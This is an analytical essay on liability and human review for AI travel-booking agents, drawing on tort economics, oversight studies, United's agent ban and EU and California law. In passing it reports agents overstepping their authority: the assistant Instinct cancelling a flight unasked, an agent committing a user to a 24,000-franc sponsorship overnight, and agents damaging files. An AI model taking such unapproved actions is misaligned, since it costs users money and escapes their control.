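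Giving reviewers better information can be cheaper, because the seller pays to design the screen only once. The reviewer needs the customer's own words beside the booking, with the date, destination and cancellation terms easy to compare. Poor screens can lead reviewers to approve harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 31 of them partly to approval requests that didn't make the command's effect clear.

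*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of displaying a web agent's completed work to 12 people. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, but took about two minutes longer on each. The tasks differed between displays, so the display may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers built the list into a full interface and tested it on 12 other people, participants found errors faster but were hardly more accurate overall. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. A travel seller's reviewer could likewise become more confident in a wrong July ticket if it had a row of green ticks beside it, particularly if the agent supplied the ticks.

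Schlicker and colleagues had half of their physicians decide before seeing the AI's answer, which might be expected to prevent deference, but this didn't improve their accuracy. When the AI was always wrong, that half did worse than the others, at 52% compared with 65%. The method also takes more work, since the reviewer has to repeat part of the agent's job.

A reviewer who finds an error must also be free to refuse the booking. A "reject" button is not enough if the reviewer has an hourly quota, because every refusal takes time. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* sometimes skipped review under time pressure, and a quota creates the same pressure all day. Deployers who give reviewers real authority have to accept delays and some mistaken refusals. In Yan's experiment, the people who reviewed every action also blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required. At that rate,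 a reviewer of 1,000 bookings with ten errors would stop 58 correct bookings along with six wrong ones. If each mistaken refusal cost $10 to fix, the full check's net saving would fall from $0.90 per booking to about $0.32.

Sending people fewer and riskier cases should make errors more common among the cases they see. In the earlier calculation, the risky fifth of bookings had an error rate of 3% instead of 1%, and the evidence on rare targets suggests that reviewers would miss a smaller share of the errors. They may not always do so, however. Yan had software handle eight of the 18 actions for one group and send the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who saw everything. The seller also has to pay for the sorting. How many cases need a person depends on more than the agent's accuracy.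 *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems with nearly equal accuracy, but to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's cases and 30% of the other's.

The seller can measure the catch rate, and may also raise it, by planting test errors. It adds wrong bookings to the reviewers' queue, makes sure that approving one doesn't buy a real ticket, and counts how many the reviewers stop. Planting 100 errors would cost $150 in review time. If reviewers caught 60 of them, the true catch rate would be between about 50% and 70%. The seller could also estimate its agent's real error rate. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and find six errors in 1,000 real bookings, the agent probably made about ten errors in those bookings.

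Epping and colleagues tested the effect on attention in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on these. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells among these test images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images, where the share stayed at 20%. They also raised more false alarms.

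If the travel seller planted one wrong booking for every ten real ones, the error rate that reviewers see would rise from 1% to 10%. Reviewing each real booking would cost $0.15 more, so planting errors would pay for itself if the catch rate rose by about four percentage points, leaving aside any extra false alarms. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed from 8% to 75% of hidden defects, depending on the task. *EduPanel* (2026), which planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos, found that experts caught 29% of the smaller errors and 55% of the largest. A seller that plants only flights to the wrong continent will therefore measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers achieve on flights in the wrong month.

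## How much is handed to the agent: the activity level

A travel seller that checks every booking as carefully as it should will still send some travellers to Rome in the wrong month. The number of these errors depends partly on how many bookings it gives to the agent instead of an employee. Economists call that number of bookings the seller's activity level. The term means how often someone does something risky, as opposed to how carefully they do it each time.

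### The loss that due care leaves

Shavell's 1980 article shows that negligence and strict liability can lead to the same level of care but different levels of activity. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. When deciding how often to engage in the risky activity, it therefore counts the cost of care but ignores the expected loss that remains after due care (the residual loss). As a result, it engages in the activity too often. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the residual loss and so takes it into account.

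In the example, errors that get past the full check cause an expected loss of $1.60 per booking. Suppose that giving a particular booking to the agent saves the seller $2.50 of an employee's time, before the cost of review and any losses from errors. Assume for now that the employee would have made no mistakes. Under negligence, the seller spends $1.50 on the check, owes nothing for the errors that get through and keeps $1.00, so it uses the agent. But the traveller bears the expected loss of $1.60, so together they are $0.60 worse off than if an employee had handled the booking. Under strict liability, the seller would have to pay for that loss and would be $0.60 worse off itself, so it would give the booking to an employee.

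The same reasoning extends the accident model to many bookings. Let n be the number of bookings the agent makes and b(n) the seller's total gain from them before review and losses. The best n makes this amount as large as possible:

b(n) − n(x + p(x)h)

The seller should keep handing bookings to the agent until the next one would earn only x + p(x)h, which is $3.10. Under negligence, the seller keeps handing them over until the next one would earn only x, which is $1.50.

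Suppose the seller has 1,000 bookings a day and its gains from using the agent are spread evenly between $0 and $5.

| Daily result | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings given to the agent and fully checked | 700 | 380 |
| Seller's profit from using the agent | $1,225 | $361 |
| Losses left with travellers | $1,120 | $0 |
| Net gain | $105 | $361 |

The 320 extra bookings under negligence cost $256 more than they earn. Negligence also produces almost twice as many human checks, but many of them are on bookings that a person should have made instead of the agent. The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of how well a liability rule works.

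Employees make mistakes too. If they get 0.25% of bookings wrong, their errors cost $1.00 per booking, and switching to the checked agent adds only $0.60 of expected loss. Giving the agent the $2.50 booking then yields a net gain of $0.40. If employees made more errors than the checked agent, a seller under negligence would use the agent too little, because the seller would ignore the losses the agent prevented. *Liability for Robots* (2021), an economic analysis of accidents caused by automated machines, predicts that machine errors will cost society far less than human negligence. If that holds for bookings, there is mostly no need to worry that sellers will use the agent too much.

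### Keeping risky bookings away from the agent

The seller can also choose which bookings to hand to the agent. In the earlier example, the agent got 3% of the risky fifth of bookings wrong and 0.5% of the rest. A full check on a risky booking costs $1.50 and leaves an expected loss of $4.80, for a total of $6.30. An unchecked ordinary booking has an expected loss of $2.00. If every booking earns $2.50 before review costs and expected losses, each ordinary one is worth $0.50 and each risky one loses $3.80.

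Under negligence, the seller earns $1.00 on each risky booking the agent makes and $2.50 on each ordinary one, so it gives the agent all of them. The net result is a loss of $360 per 1,000 bookings. Under strict liability, the seller gives the agent only the 800 ordinary bookings, for a net gain of $400, and employees make the 200 risky ones. Strict liability therefore eliminates human review of the agent's bookings, and this is the best available outcome because people handle the risky bookings from the start.

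### Customers and strangers

These results assume that travellers don't react to the risk. That is realistic when the victims are strangers who never agreed to a price with the company, such as pedestrians hit by its delivery van. Shavell analyses customers separately because they can refuse to buy.

A traveller who knows she will bear an expected loss of $1.60 will accept an agent's booking only if it is at least $1.60 cheaper than an employee's. A seller that gave her this discount on the $2.50 booking would lose $0.60, so it uses an employee even under negligence. Under strict liability she needs no discount, because the seller will compensate her, but the seller would still lose the same $0.60 by using the agent.

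Under negligence, this works if the buyer knows only the average risk, because the courts make sellers do the full check. If she also knew how carefully each seller checks, prices would correct both the level of care and the level of activity under any rule, even with no liability.

Suppose instead that she estimates the expected loss at $0.40. The seller can then persuade her to accept with a $0.40 discount and keep $0.60, although the booking still leaves the two of them together $0.60 worse off. The same thing happens whenever her estimate is below $1.00. She may also overestimate the loss. Giving the agent a booking that earns $4.00 before review and losses would produce a net gain of $0.90, but a traveller who expects a $3.00 loss would demand too large a discount.

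Strict liability corrects both excessive fear and overconfidence, provided that travellers trust the seller to pay in full. If travellers are too fearful, a seller can achieve the same thing by promising compensation. But if they are overconfident, the seller has little reason to make that promise, because they won't pay extra for protection they don't expect to need.

Strict liability has its own weakness, because a fully compensated traveller has no reason to avoid using the agent for her $5,000 honeymoon. Shavell shows that no liability rule can lead both injurers and victims to the right activity level, because only the party that bears the residual loss takes that loss into account. Price can again help between a seller and a customer. The seller can charge more for the honeymoon or give it to an employee, as long as the traveller says what is at stake.

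### What travellers know about the risk

Most travellers probably don't know the risk of booking through an agent. With a 1% error rate and the full check, 0.4% of bookings reach the traveller with an error. Someone who makes four bookings a year would get a faulty one about every 60 years, so she would mostly learn from experience that the agent works. Many consumers already use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots for tasks including shopping, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. This popularity is weak evidence that users have judged the risk correctly.

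A customer may not know that she is dealing with an agent. A traveller who opens Booking.com's Lola can see that she is using AI, but one who sends a request through an ordinary website may not know whether software or an employee will complete it. She can't ask for a lower price to compensate for a risk she doesn't know about.

Sellers know more, but they have reasons to keep quiet. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of liability to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Under negligence, a travel seller may likewise prefer not to measure its error rate, because a file showing a 1% rate would help a claimant prove that the full check was worth its cost.

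A company that makes 5,000 travel bookings a year would see about 20 errors, enough to compare sellers roughly and negotiate over price or compensation. Price is therefore more likely to correct the activity level in business travel than in family holidays, so the case for strict liability is stronger for family holidays.

Strict liability can also reduce an activity too much if it benefits people the injurer can't charge. This is part of Ramakrishnan's case for using negligence to govern developers of large general-purpose models. In the example, $0.60 of such benefits would make the $2.50 booking break even. But the argument is weaker for travel selling, because the customer who pays for a booking is the main person who benefits from it.

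### Autonomy as care or activity

A seller also decides what the agent may do without a person's approval. The seller could let the agent search for flights but leave the purchase to a person, or let the agent buy, cancel and rebook as well. Giving the agent more autonomy looks like taking less care, because a person approves fewer of its actions. It also increases the activity level, because the agent does more.

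Under negligence, this distinction affects who pays, because courts judge whether someone checked a booking but seldom whether the agent should have had the task at all. To decide whether the seller should have given the agent the $2.50 booking, a court would need to know how much the seller gained by using it. The seller should have used an employee if the gain was $2.50, but the agent was the right choice if it was $3.50. The gain differs from one booking to the next, and a traveller who sues cannot easily find out what it was.

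Some choices about autonomy are easier to judge. Requiring the user to confirm cancellations would have stopped the assistant Instinct from cancelling a flight unasked, with little burden, whereas checking bookings would not have. A court could treat that requirement as an ordinary precaution. American law also recognises negligent entrustment, under which someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be unfit can be liable for lending it. A traveller might make a similar argument against a seller that gave multi-city trips to an agent it knew to be bad at them.

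Permission settings leave a record that a court can examine, but the court will probably find fault only when the seller gave the agent a plainly unnecessary or dangerous power. Negligence liability does little to limit autonomy for the many tasks that are slightly unprofitable once all losses are counted. To limit autonomy for those tasks, the law has to make the seller bear the residual loss or pay a price that includes it.

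*Liability for Robots* proposes such a price. The manufacturer would pay for accidents when neither the operator nor the victim was careless, and would pass the cost on to operators. This would correct a travel seller's activity level if the developer charged the seller an extra $1.60 per booking. If the developer instead added the same total to a flat annual licence fee, each additional booking would still cost the seller only $1.50, for the check.

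### Liability above the actual harm

Even full strict liability can leave products with too much autonomy if a company doesn't expect to pay for its largest failures. Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024) models partly autonomous products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can harm third parties. It assumes AI may also create a risk of harm so large that making the company pay for all of it is impractical. In its model, raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if the company does less research and development.

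The travel seller could face a similar problem if a faulty update ruined thousands of trips at once and bankrupted the company. Suppose this risk adds an expected loss of $0.50 per booking, which the seller will never pay. The true cost of a checked booking is then $3.60, but a strictly liable seller counts only $3.10. Raising damages for each ordinary error from $400 to $525 would close the gap, because 0.4% of bookings still have an error after the check and the extra $125 on those adds an average of $0.50 per booking.

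The higher damages of $525 per error would also affect when the seller reviews the agent's work. The full check would save the seller money once the agent's error rate exceeds about 0.48%, but it is worth its cost to society only above 0.625%. Between those rates, the seller would check too much unless the check also makes the large failure less likely.

The result is also harder to apply to travel because a seller's victims are its customers. If a traveller receives $525 for a $400 loss and knows how likely the loss is, the extra $125 is worth $0.50 per booking to her, so she will pay that much more for an agent's booking. The higher price cancels the effect of the extra damages on the seller. The problem doesn't arise for Chen and Hua because their victims are third parties, who pay no price. For travel, higher damages would work better if travellers were unaware of the risk or if the extra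 money went to someone else, such as a public fund.

Chen and Hua also find that, in their model, a well-designed rule can produce the right autonomy and balanced research when the research reduces AI's general risk, but no rule achieves full efficiency when the research is aimed at the extreme risk. The result is theoretical and does not show how far real companies' choices of autonomy are from the best level.

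### United's ban on outside agents

A company can also reduce the activity level to zero by refusing agents altogether. On 11 November 2026 United said it would restrict access for unauthorised third-party personal agents on its own digital platforms and through travel agencies and aggregators. It was the first US airline to do so, according to *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026). Travellers may still use AI to search for and compare flights, but a person must complete checkout and check-in (Corry, 2026, *United Airlines bans third-party AI bots from booking flights*).

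United's ban on AI agents applies however carefully the traveller supervises the agent. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers*", quotes the new contract terms, which cover an agent "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". United may cancel reservations made in breach of the terms, so even a traveller who reads every screen before the agent pays takes a new risk by using one.

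United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives several reasons for the restriction. Sharing account credentials with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information, and the assistant may make unintended purchases, change the account or spend the customer's miles. Automated actions could also break federal aviation and transport rules. United's example is check-in, where a person must acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

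There are commercial reasons as well. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that chief executive Scott Kirby doesn't want agents to come between the airline and its passengers, as online travel agencies did a generation ago, and that searches by AI bots already cost the airline money. Cross gives no source for these remarks, but the concern is common. Aviation Week warns that airlines could lose influence over pricing, extras and loyalty if agents come to control booking decisions.

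The ban is therefore weak evidence about liability. Unintended purchases and broken rules could cost United money, but it would have reason to keep outside agents away even if it never had to pay for their mistakes. Other US airlines have made different choices under the same federal rules. Cross reports that Southwest lets ChatGPT users browse its flights, then sends them to its own website. Delta has no arrangement for outside agents to book flights but lets its own assistant book them. These differences suggest that business strategy matters, although the airlines' systems and contracts may differ too.

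United's position also differs from that of the travel seller in the example, who forgoes a $2.50 gain by not using its own agent. When United blocks someone else's agent, most of the lost convenience would have gone to the traveller and the agent's developer. United may therefore block agents whose benefits exceed all the losses they cause. But it also pays for the bots' searches whether or not they lead to a sale, much as a stranger bears the losses from an accident. Unless it can charge for those searches, its main defence is to restrict access.

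Under the ban, travellers who still use an agent to find flights must complete the checkout themselves. This gives them another chance to notice that the ticket is for July, and United doesn't pay for their time. It is uncertain how long the airline can insist on this. Raj Ananthanpillai, whose company Trua sells identity verification, argues in Smalley (2026), *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, that blocking agents "just delays the inevitable" and that companies should make wider use of verified identity tokens.

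## Deployer, developer or traveller: who should bear the loss

A travel seller that has to pay for its agent's errors has a reason to check bookings and to keep risky ones away from the agent. But the developer, usually a different company, can make the agent less likely to confuse June with July, and the traveller can read her confirmation. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. A court then only has to identify this party, often called the least cost avoider, and can leave it to decide which precautions are worth their cost.

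This works well when one party has a clear advantage. If the traveller types July when she means June, only she can easily notice the mistake. Most agent errors are harder to assign, because the developer controls the agent's error rate and the seller controls how many errors its reviewers catch. Suppose the developer could halve the error rate by spending $1.00 per booking on training and testing. The seller's full check still costs $1.50 and catches 60% of errors, and an error still costs $400.

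| Who acts | Total cost per booking at a 2% error rate | Total cost per booking at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| Seller checks | $4.70 | $3.10 |
| Developer improves the agent | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| Both | $4.10 | $3.30 |

At a 2% error rate, the seller should check and the developer should spend the dollar to improve the agent, so there is no single cheapest avoider. If only one of them has to pay for errors, that one will act, but the other will have little reason to. At a 1% error rate, only the developer should act, so who should bear the loss depends on how good the agent already is.

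### A model with hidden accuracy

The theoretical paper *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this conflict between review and accuracy. The deployer (the "operator" in the paper) chooses between a safe option that earns nothing extra and a risky one that earns V. For a travel seller, the risky option might be a cheap trip on two separate tickets, which can strand the traveller if the first flight is late. The risky option turns out badly with probability q. The traveller then suffers harm H, and the deployer suffers a reputational loss d even if someone else pays the damages.

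An AI system recommends one of two options. Its accuracy p is the probability that it works from sound information, in which case its recommendation is right. Otherwise the recommendation is right half the time, so overall it is right with probability (1 + p)/2. The deployer can pay k for a check, which exposes unsound information with probability m. This probability is close to the share of errors caught, but a check can also reject a recommendation that was right by chance.

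At the start, the risky option is randomly either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The developer's AI starts with an accuracy p₀ that everyone knows. The developer decides how much to improve it and sets a price. The deployer sees the price but not the improvement. If the deployer buys the AI, it reads the AI's recommendation, decides whether to check it and then picks an option, after which gains and losses occur.

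### If the deployer pays

Under deployer liability, the deployer receives V and bears k, d and H, which are all the gains and costs that its own choices affect. It therefore checks exactly when checking is worth the cost. Let A be the expected loss from taking the risky option without any advice:

A = q(H + d) − V

A check that exposes unsound information saves A, because the deployer then takes the safe option instead. After a favourable recommendation, the deployer checks if the AI's accuracy lies between these two values:

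lower limit = [(1 − m)A + k] / [(1 − m)A + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)]

upper limit = [mA − k] / [mA − k + 2(1 − q)k]

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. These values give A = 3.2 and limits of 0.84/6.16 (about 0.14) and 2.36/2.64 (about 0.89). Below 0.14, even a checked recommendation is too unreliable, so the deployer takes the safe option without using the AI. Between 0.14 and 0.89, the deployer checks, and above 0.89 it follows favourable recommendations without checking them. Because coin tosses are right half the time, these limits correspond to an AI that is right about 57% and 95% of the time.

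Deployer liability has a weakness: it gives the developer no reason to improve the AI. Suppose the developer offers to raise the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 for a higher price. Once paid, it makes more money by skipping the work, since the deployer can't tell whether the AI has improved and the developer won't pay for the accidents. The deployer foresees this and refuses to pay extra, so accuracy stays at its starting level, p₀.

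### If the developer pays

Under developer liability, the developer pays H when the deployer follows a wrong recommendation. If the deployer never checks, one more percentage point of accuracy saves the developer 0.01 × qH/2, or 0.03 with the paper's numbers. The developer keeps improving the AI until the next point would cost more than that.

The deployer now risks only its reputation. With d = 4, the expected reputational loss from taking the risky option without checking is 1.2, below the gain of 4, so the deployer never checks and takes the risky option on every favourable recommendation. With the paper's parameters and its assumption about the cost of improving accuracy, the two rules compare as follows. The net gain is what the deployer and developer earn together after paying for harm, review and improvement.

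| Starting accuracy | Net gain if the deployer pays | Net gain if the developer pays | Decisions ending in harm if the deployer pays | Decisions ending in harm if the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.9 | 2.36 | 2.60 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Developer liability is better than deployer liability only when the AI's starting accuracy is above about 0.65. When the AI is poor, the harm prevented by checking outweighs any improvement the developer would make. When the AI is good enough that nobody would check it anyway, deployer liability loses its advantage, but developer liability still leads to a more accurate AI. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

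At a starting accuracy of 0.7, harm is about three times as common under developer liability, yet the net gain is slightly higher because the deployer saves the cost of checking and takes more of the good opportunities. Lawmakers who care more about accidents than about total gains would therefore switch to developer liability later than the model implies. The 0.65 figure shouldn't be read as a forecast for real booking agents, because it comes from numbers chosen for illustration.

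### Too much review, and reviewers who are too good

The deployer's reputation can change these results. If its reputational loss, d, exceeds V/q, which is 13.3 here, the deployer has reason to check the AI even when the developer pays the damages. With d at 20, a deployer that bears the harm leaves the AI unused at accuracies below 0.25 and checks it from 0.25 to 0.96. If the developer bears the harm, the deployer checks from 0.10 to 0.83. Developer liability therefore leads to too much review between 0.10 and 0.25, where the deployer pays to check an AI it shouldn't use at all, and too little between 0.83 and 0.96.

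Better reviewers can also lead to a less accurate AI. When the deployer checks, it stops some of the harm that the developer would otherwise pay for, so extra accuracy is worth less to the developer. If reviewers catch 80% of unsound recommendations, extra accuracy is worth only a fifth as much. Suppose d is 20 and the AI's accuracy starts at 0.75. If reviewers catch only 30%, the deployer doesn't check, and the developer raises accuracy to 0.85. If they catch 80%, the deployer checks, and the developer raises accuracy only to 0.77. Harm still falls in this example, from 2.3% of decisions to 0.7%. De Chiara and colleagues show that accuracy can also fall too far, because the developer considers its own damages but not the deployer's costs.

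A better starting technology can also increase harm in a similar way. With d still at 20 and reviewers catching 80% of errors, raising the starting accuracy from 0.815 to 0.816 makes the deployer stop checking. The developer responds by raising accuracy to 0.91 instead of 0.83, but the share of decisions that cause harm still rises from 0.5% to 1.4%.

These cases probably matter less for a website with many occasional customers than for a corporate travel agency with a few large clients. One ruined trip is unlikely to cost the website more than three times what it earns from a risky booking, but it could well cost the agency that much if the client leaves.

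### Whether the seller can see accuracy

The argument for developer liability depends on the deployer being unable to see how accurate the agent is. De Chiara and colleagues find that if the deployer could see this, deployer liability alone would lead to the right amount of both human review and improvement to the agent. The deployer would pay more for a more accurate agent, which would give the developer a reason to build one.

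A travel seller can partly measure its agent's accuracy by checking bookings. A sample of 1,000 is too small to distinguish reliably between error rates of 1% and 0.5%, but 20,000 bookings would contain about 200 errors at the higher rate and about 100 at the lower, a difference that chance rarely produces. A big seller that already checks its bookings could collect this evidence in weeks. A small one might need years, and every update to the agent would make the earlier count less useful. The case for making developers pay for errors is therefore stronger when their customers are small sellers.

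### Sharing the loss

The seller and the developer could split the loss. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a larger share for the deployer improves review, while a larger share for the developer improves accuracy. But a split can fail when both should act. At a 2% error rate in the booking example, the best outcome is that the developer halves the rate and the seller still checks. The check then prevents $2.40 of loss for $1.50, so the seller will check only if it bears at least 62.5% of the loss. The improvement costs $1.00 and prevents $1.60 of the loss that gets past the check, so the developer also has to bear at least 62.5%. These shares add up to 125%, so no split can give both enough reason to act.

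Making developers pay more can also affect who gets to use AI. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) considers a manufacturer that can build a more or a less autonomous system. People are less attentive when the system is more autonomous, so they do more harm when they have to step in. In a numerical example, the more autonomous system is still better for society, but a manufacturer that pays no damages earns 11 from the less autonomous system and only 7 from the more autonomous one. If it pays all the damages and sells to everyone, it loses 1 on the less autonomous system and earns 1 from the more autonomous one.

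But a quarter of the users in the example overlook the harm that their own inattention causes, so they won't pay as much for the AI. Obidzinski and Oytana point out that a fully liable manufacturer could earn 2 by raising its price and selling the more autonomous system only to the other users. By the same figures, it would earn 5.5 by selling them the less autonomous one. Full manufacturer liability would then lead to the worse product and fewer users. The example is invented, but it shows why a developer may respond to liability by raising its price instead of improving its agent.

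### Leaving the remaining loss with the developer

Another way to combine the two incentives is to make a careless seller or traveller bear the loss, and the developer bear it if neither was careless. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, call this manufacturer residual liability. The same rule could correct the seller's activity level, and it applies even if the machine was not legally defective.

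In the 2% example, this rule leads both the seller and the developer to take precautions, which a split does not. A seller that skips the check has to pay for every error, so it spends the $1.50. The developer then bears the $3.20 of loss from errors the check misses, so it spends $1.00 to reduce that loss to $1.60. The total cost is $4.10. Each faces the whole loss when deciding on its own precaution, so there is no need for shares that add up to more than 100%.

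The rule requires a court to know how much care to expect from the seller. At a 1% error rate, the developer should improve the agent and the seller should stop checking, at a total cost of $3.00. If the court still requires the full check, the seller will keep doing it, and the improvement would prevent only $0.80 of loss for $1.00. The developer would then skip the improvement, and the total cost would be $3.10. Requiring too much review can therefore lead to a worse agent. The seller might also satisfy the court with a recorded click, which would move the loss to the developer without catching many errors.

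Guerra and colleagues limit their proposal to machines that a person still partly controls, and to victims other than the operator. Hay and Spier proposed a rule in 2005 that has a similar name but a different purpose. As Obidzinski and Oytana explain, it would make manufacturers pay only the part of the damages that the product's user can't afford.

### Adjusting ordinary tort law

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch argues that tort law, the law on compensating people for wrongful harm, needs adjustment for AI agents but not replacement. Herbosch considers the developer generally the least cost avoider (the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost), because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and argues that it should therefore face something close to strict liability. American law mostly doesn't go that far, since courts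 are likely to treat a wrong output as a design defect and ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available. Herbosch suggests treating poor training as a manufacturing defect instead, which would bring strict liability.

For deployers, Herbosch prefers negligence, with a duty of care that grows with what they know about the agent. A travel seller that knows its agent gets 3% of multi-city trips wrong would have to take more care with those trips than a seller whose developer told it nothing. For an expert deployer using a simple tool with well-described limits, the standard would come close to strict liability. Developers would then have a reason to tell deployers about their agents' weaknesses.

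This could help with hidden accuracy, because a deployer that knows the error rate can pay more for a better agent. But the warning has to be specific. A general notice that the agent may make mistakes doesn't help the seller decide how many bookings to check, and a developer that could escape liability with such a notice would have little reason to measure the error rate.

Under Herbosch's proposal, people who had no say in the use of an agent could claim against both the developer and the deployer. A deployer's carelessness wouldn't normally free the developer, whereas under manufacturer residual liability it would. Herbosch worries that developers would otherwise design agents to highlight the deployer's negligence instead of preventing harm. A developer might, for instance, add approval screens that catch few errors but leave the seller at fault for most of them. Keeping both parties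 liable prevents this tactic, but the court then has to divide the loss, which raises the problem of shares described above.

### What the law covers in December 2026

The EU law closest to developer liability is the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and its recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers (DataGuidance, *EU*). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), and it covers products placed on the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

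The directive won't help the traveller with the July ticket. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss without any of these, does not trigger liability by itself. The traveller lost only money, on a wasted fare and an expensive replacement. If an agent deleted her family photographs while searching her computer for a passport scan, she might have a claim. American product liability law also excludes purely economic loss, Herbosch notes, so treating poor training as a manufacturing defect wouldn't get her money back either.

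The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. Herbosch explains that once a victim had shown both fault and harm, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The presumption would have been most useful to a traveller suing the developer, with whom she has no contract. She would still have had to prove fault, so the directive would not have introduced strict liability for booking errors.

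California's AB 316 deals with a narrower problem. It prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). Neither a travel seller nor its developer can therefore escape liability merely by blaming the agent, but the law doesn't settle how they should divide the loss. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. For the July ticket, the log could show whether the traveller wrote the wrong month, the agent changed it, or a reviewer approved the change, but not whether a better agent or a fuller check would have prevented the error more cheaply.

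### What contracts do with the loss

For purely financial losses, contracts therefore largely determine whether the developer pays anything. Many model companies' terms place liability on the business using the model, so the outcome is close to deployer liability, at least where the seller has to compensate the traveller. In that case, De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts reasonable review by the seller but too little investment in accuracy by the developer. Real developers also compete for customers who can test their products, so the prediction probably exaggerates the underinvestment. Travel law gives some sellers rights of redress against their suppliers, but a seller will usually need a contract that lets it recover money from its developer.

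A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. De Chiara and colleagues cite Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers who face copyright claims over its AI's output. They suggest that such a promise can encourage customers to use the AI and commit the developer to improving it, because the developer will have to pay if the AI infringes. A booking agent's developer could similarly pay the seller a fixed sum for each error above an agreed rate. The developer and seller would have to agree on what counts as an error, and the seller would have to keep looking for errors even if the payments covered its losses.

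Sellers can try to pass losses on to travellers through similar terms. The worst case in the model occurs if these terms hold and the developer is also protected. The seller then checks only as much as its reputation requires, and liability gives the developer no reason to improve the agent. The traveller can read her confirmation, but she can't retrain the agent or hire reviewers. The EU directive bars manufacturers from using contract terms to avoid liability to an injured person, but only for the kinds of damage it covers.

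A traveller who uses her own assistant both chooses how much to let it do and bears the loss. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a talk or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. People in his position already have a strong reason to supervise their agents, since they pay for the mistakes. Leaving the whole loss with them does little to make the developer add a confirmation step before the agent commits their money.

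## When a recorded approval counts as care: nominal review

A business may owe less, or nothing, for its agent's error if it can show that a person approved the action. This gives it a reason to pay for approvals even if they catch few errors. The travel seller's $0.25 click catches 5% of errors and never has the lowest total cost, so a seller that buys it must have another reason. The click is nominal review if that reason is a legal defence or a better public image.

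The argument that liability leads deployers to nominal review has three premises:

Premise 1: A deployer that has a person review its agent's actions is less likely to have to pay for the agent's errors.

Premise 2: A court can see that a person approved an action, but not how carefully the person looked at it.

Premise 3: A shallow check costs less than a careful one.

Conclusion: Deployers pay for the shallow check.

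If all three premises were always true, a deployer that wanted only to keep its costs down would behave this way. But the first is true under some liability rules and not others, the second is only partly true, and the third leaves out some costs.

### Whether review reduces liability

Under strict liability, premise 1 is false. The seller pays for every error that reaches a traveller, whether or not an employee approved the booking, so the click only raises the seller's expected cost from $4.00 to $4.05 per booking. The same is true of breach of contract, unless the contract gives an approval legal effect.

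Under a negligence rule, review reduces liability only if the court accepts it as reasonable care. A well-informed court would not accept a click of approval in place of a full check that is worth its cost.

Premise 1 is most clearly true under conditional liability, which lets the deployer escape liability if it reviewed the agent's output. If any approval is a full defence, the seller expects to pay $4.00 per booking with no review, $1.50 with the full check and $0.25 with the click, so it will choose the click. The total cost per booking is then $4.05, the seller's $0.25 plus $3.80 of expected loss that falls on someone else. That is $0.05 more than with no review and $0.95 more than with the full check.

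Conditional liability can still have advantages. In the version that De Chiara and colleagues analyse, the developer pays for the harm if the deployer has reviewed the AI's recommendation. This gives the deployer a reason to review and the developer a reason to make the AI more accurate, because the developer pays for the errors that reviewers miss. Full deployer liability can be better than both this rule and ordinary developer liability only if several conditions hold, including that a court can't verify what the review found. How well conditional liability works therefore depends heavily on premise 2.

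### Paying for a review that changes nothing

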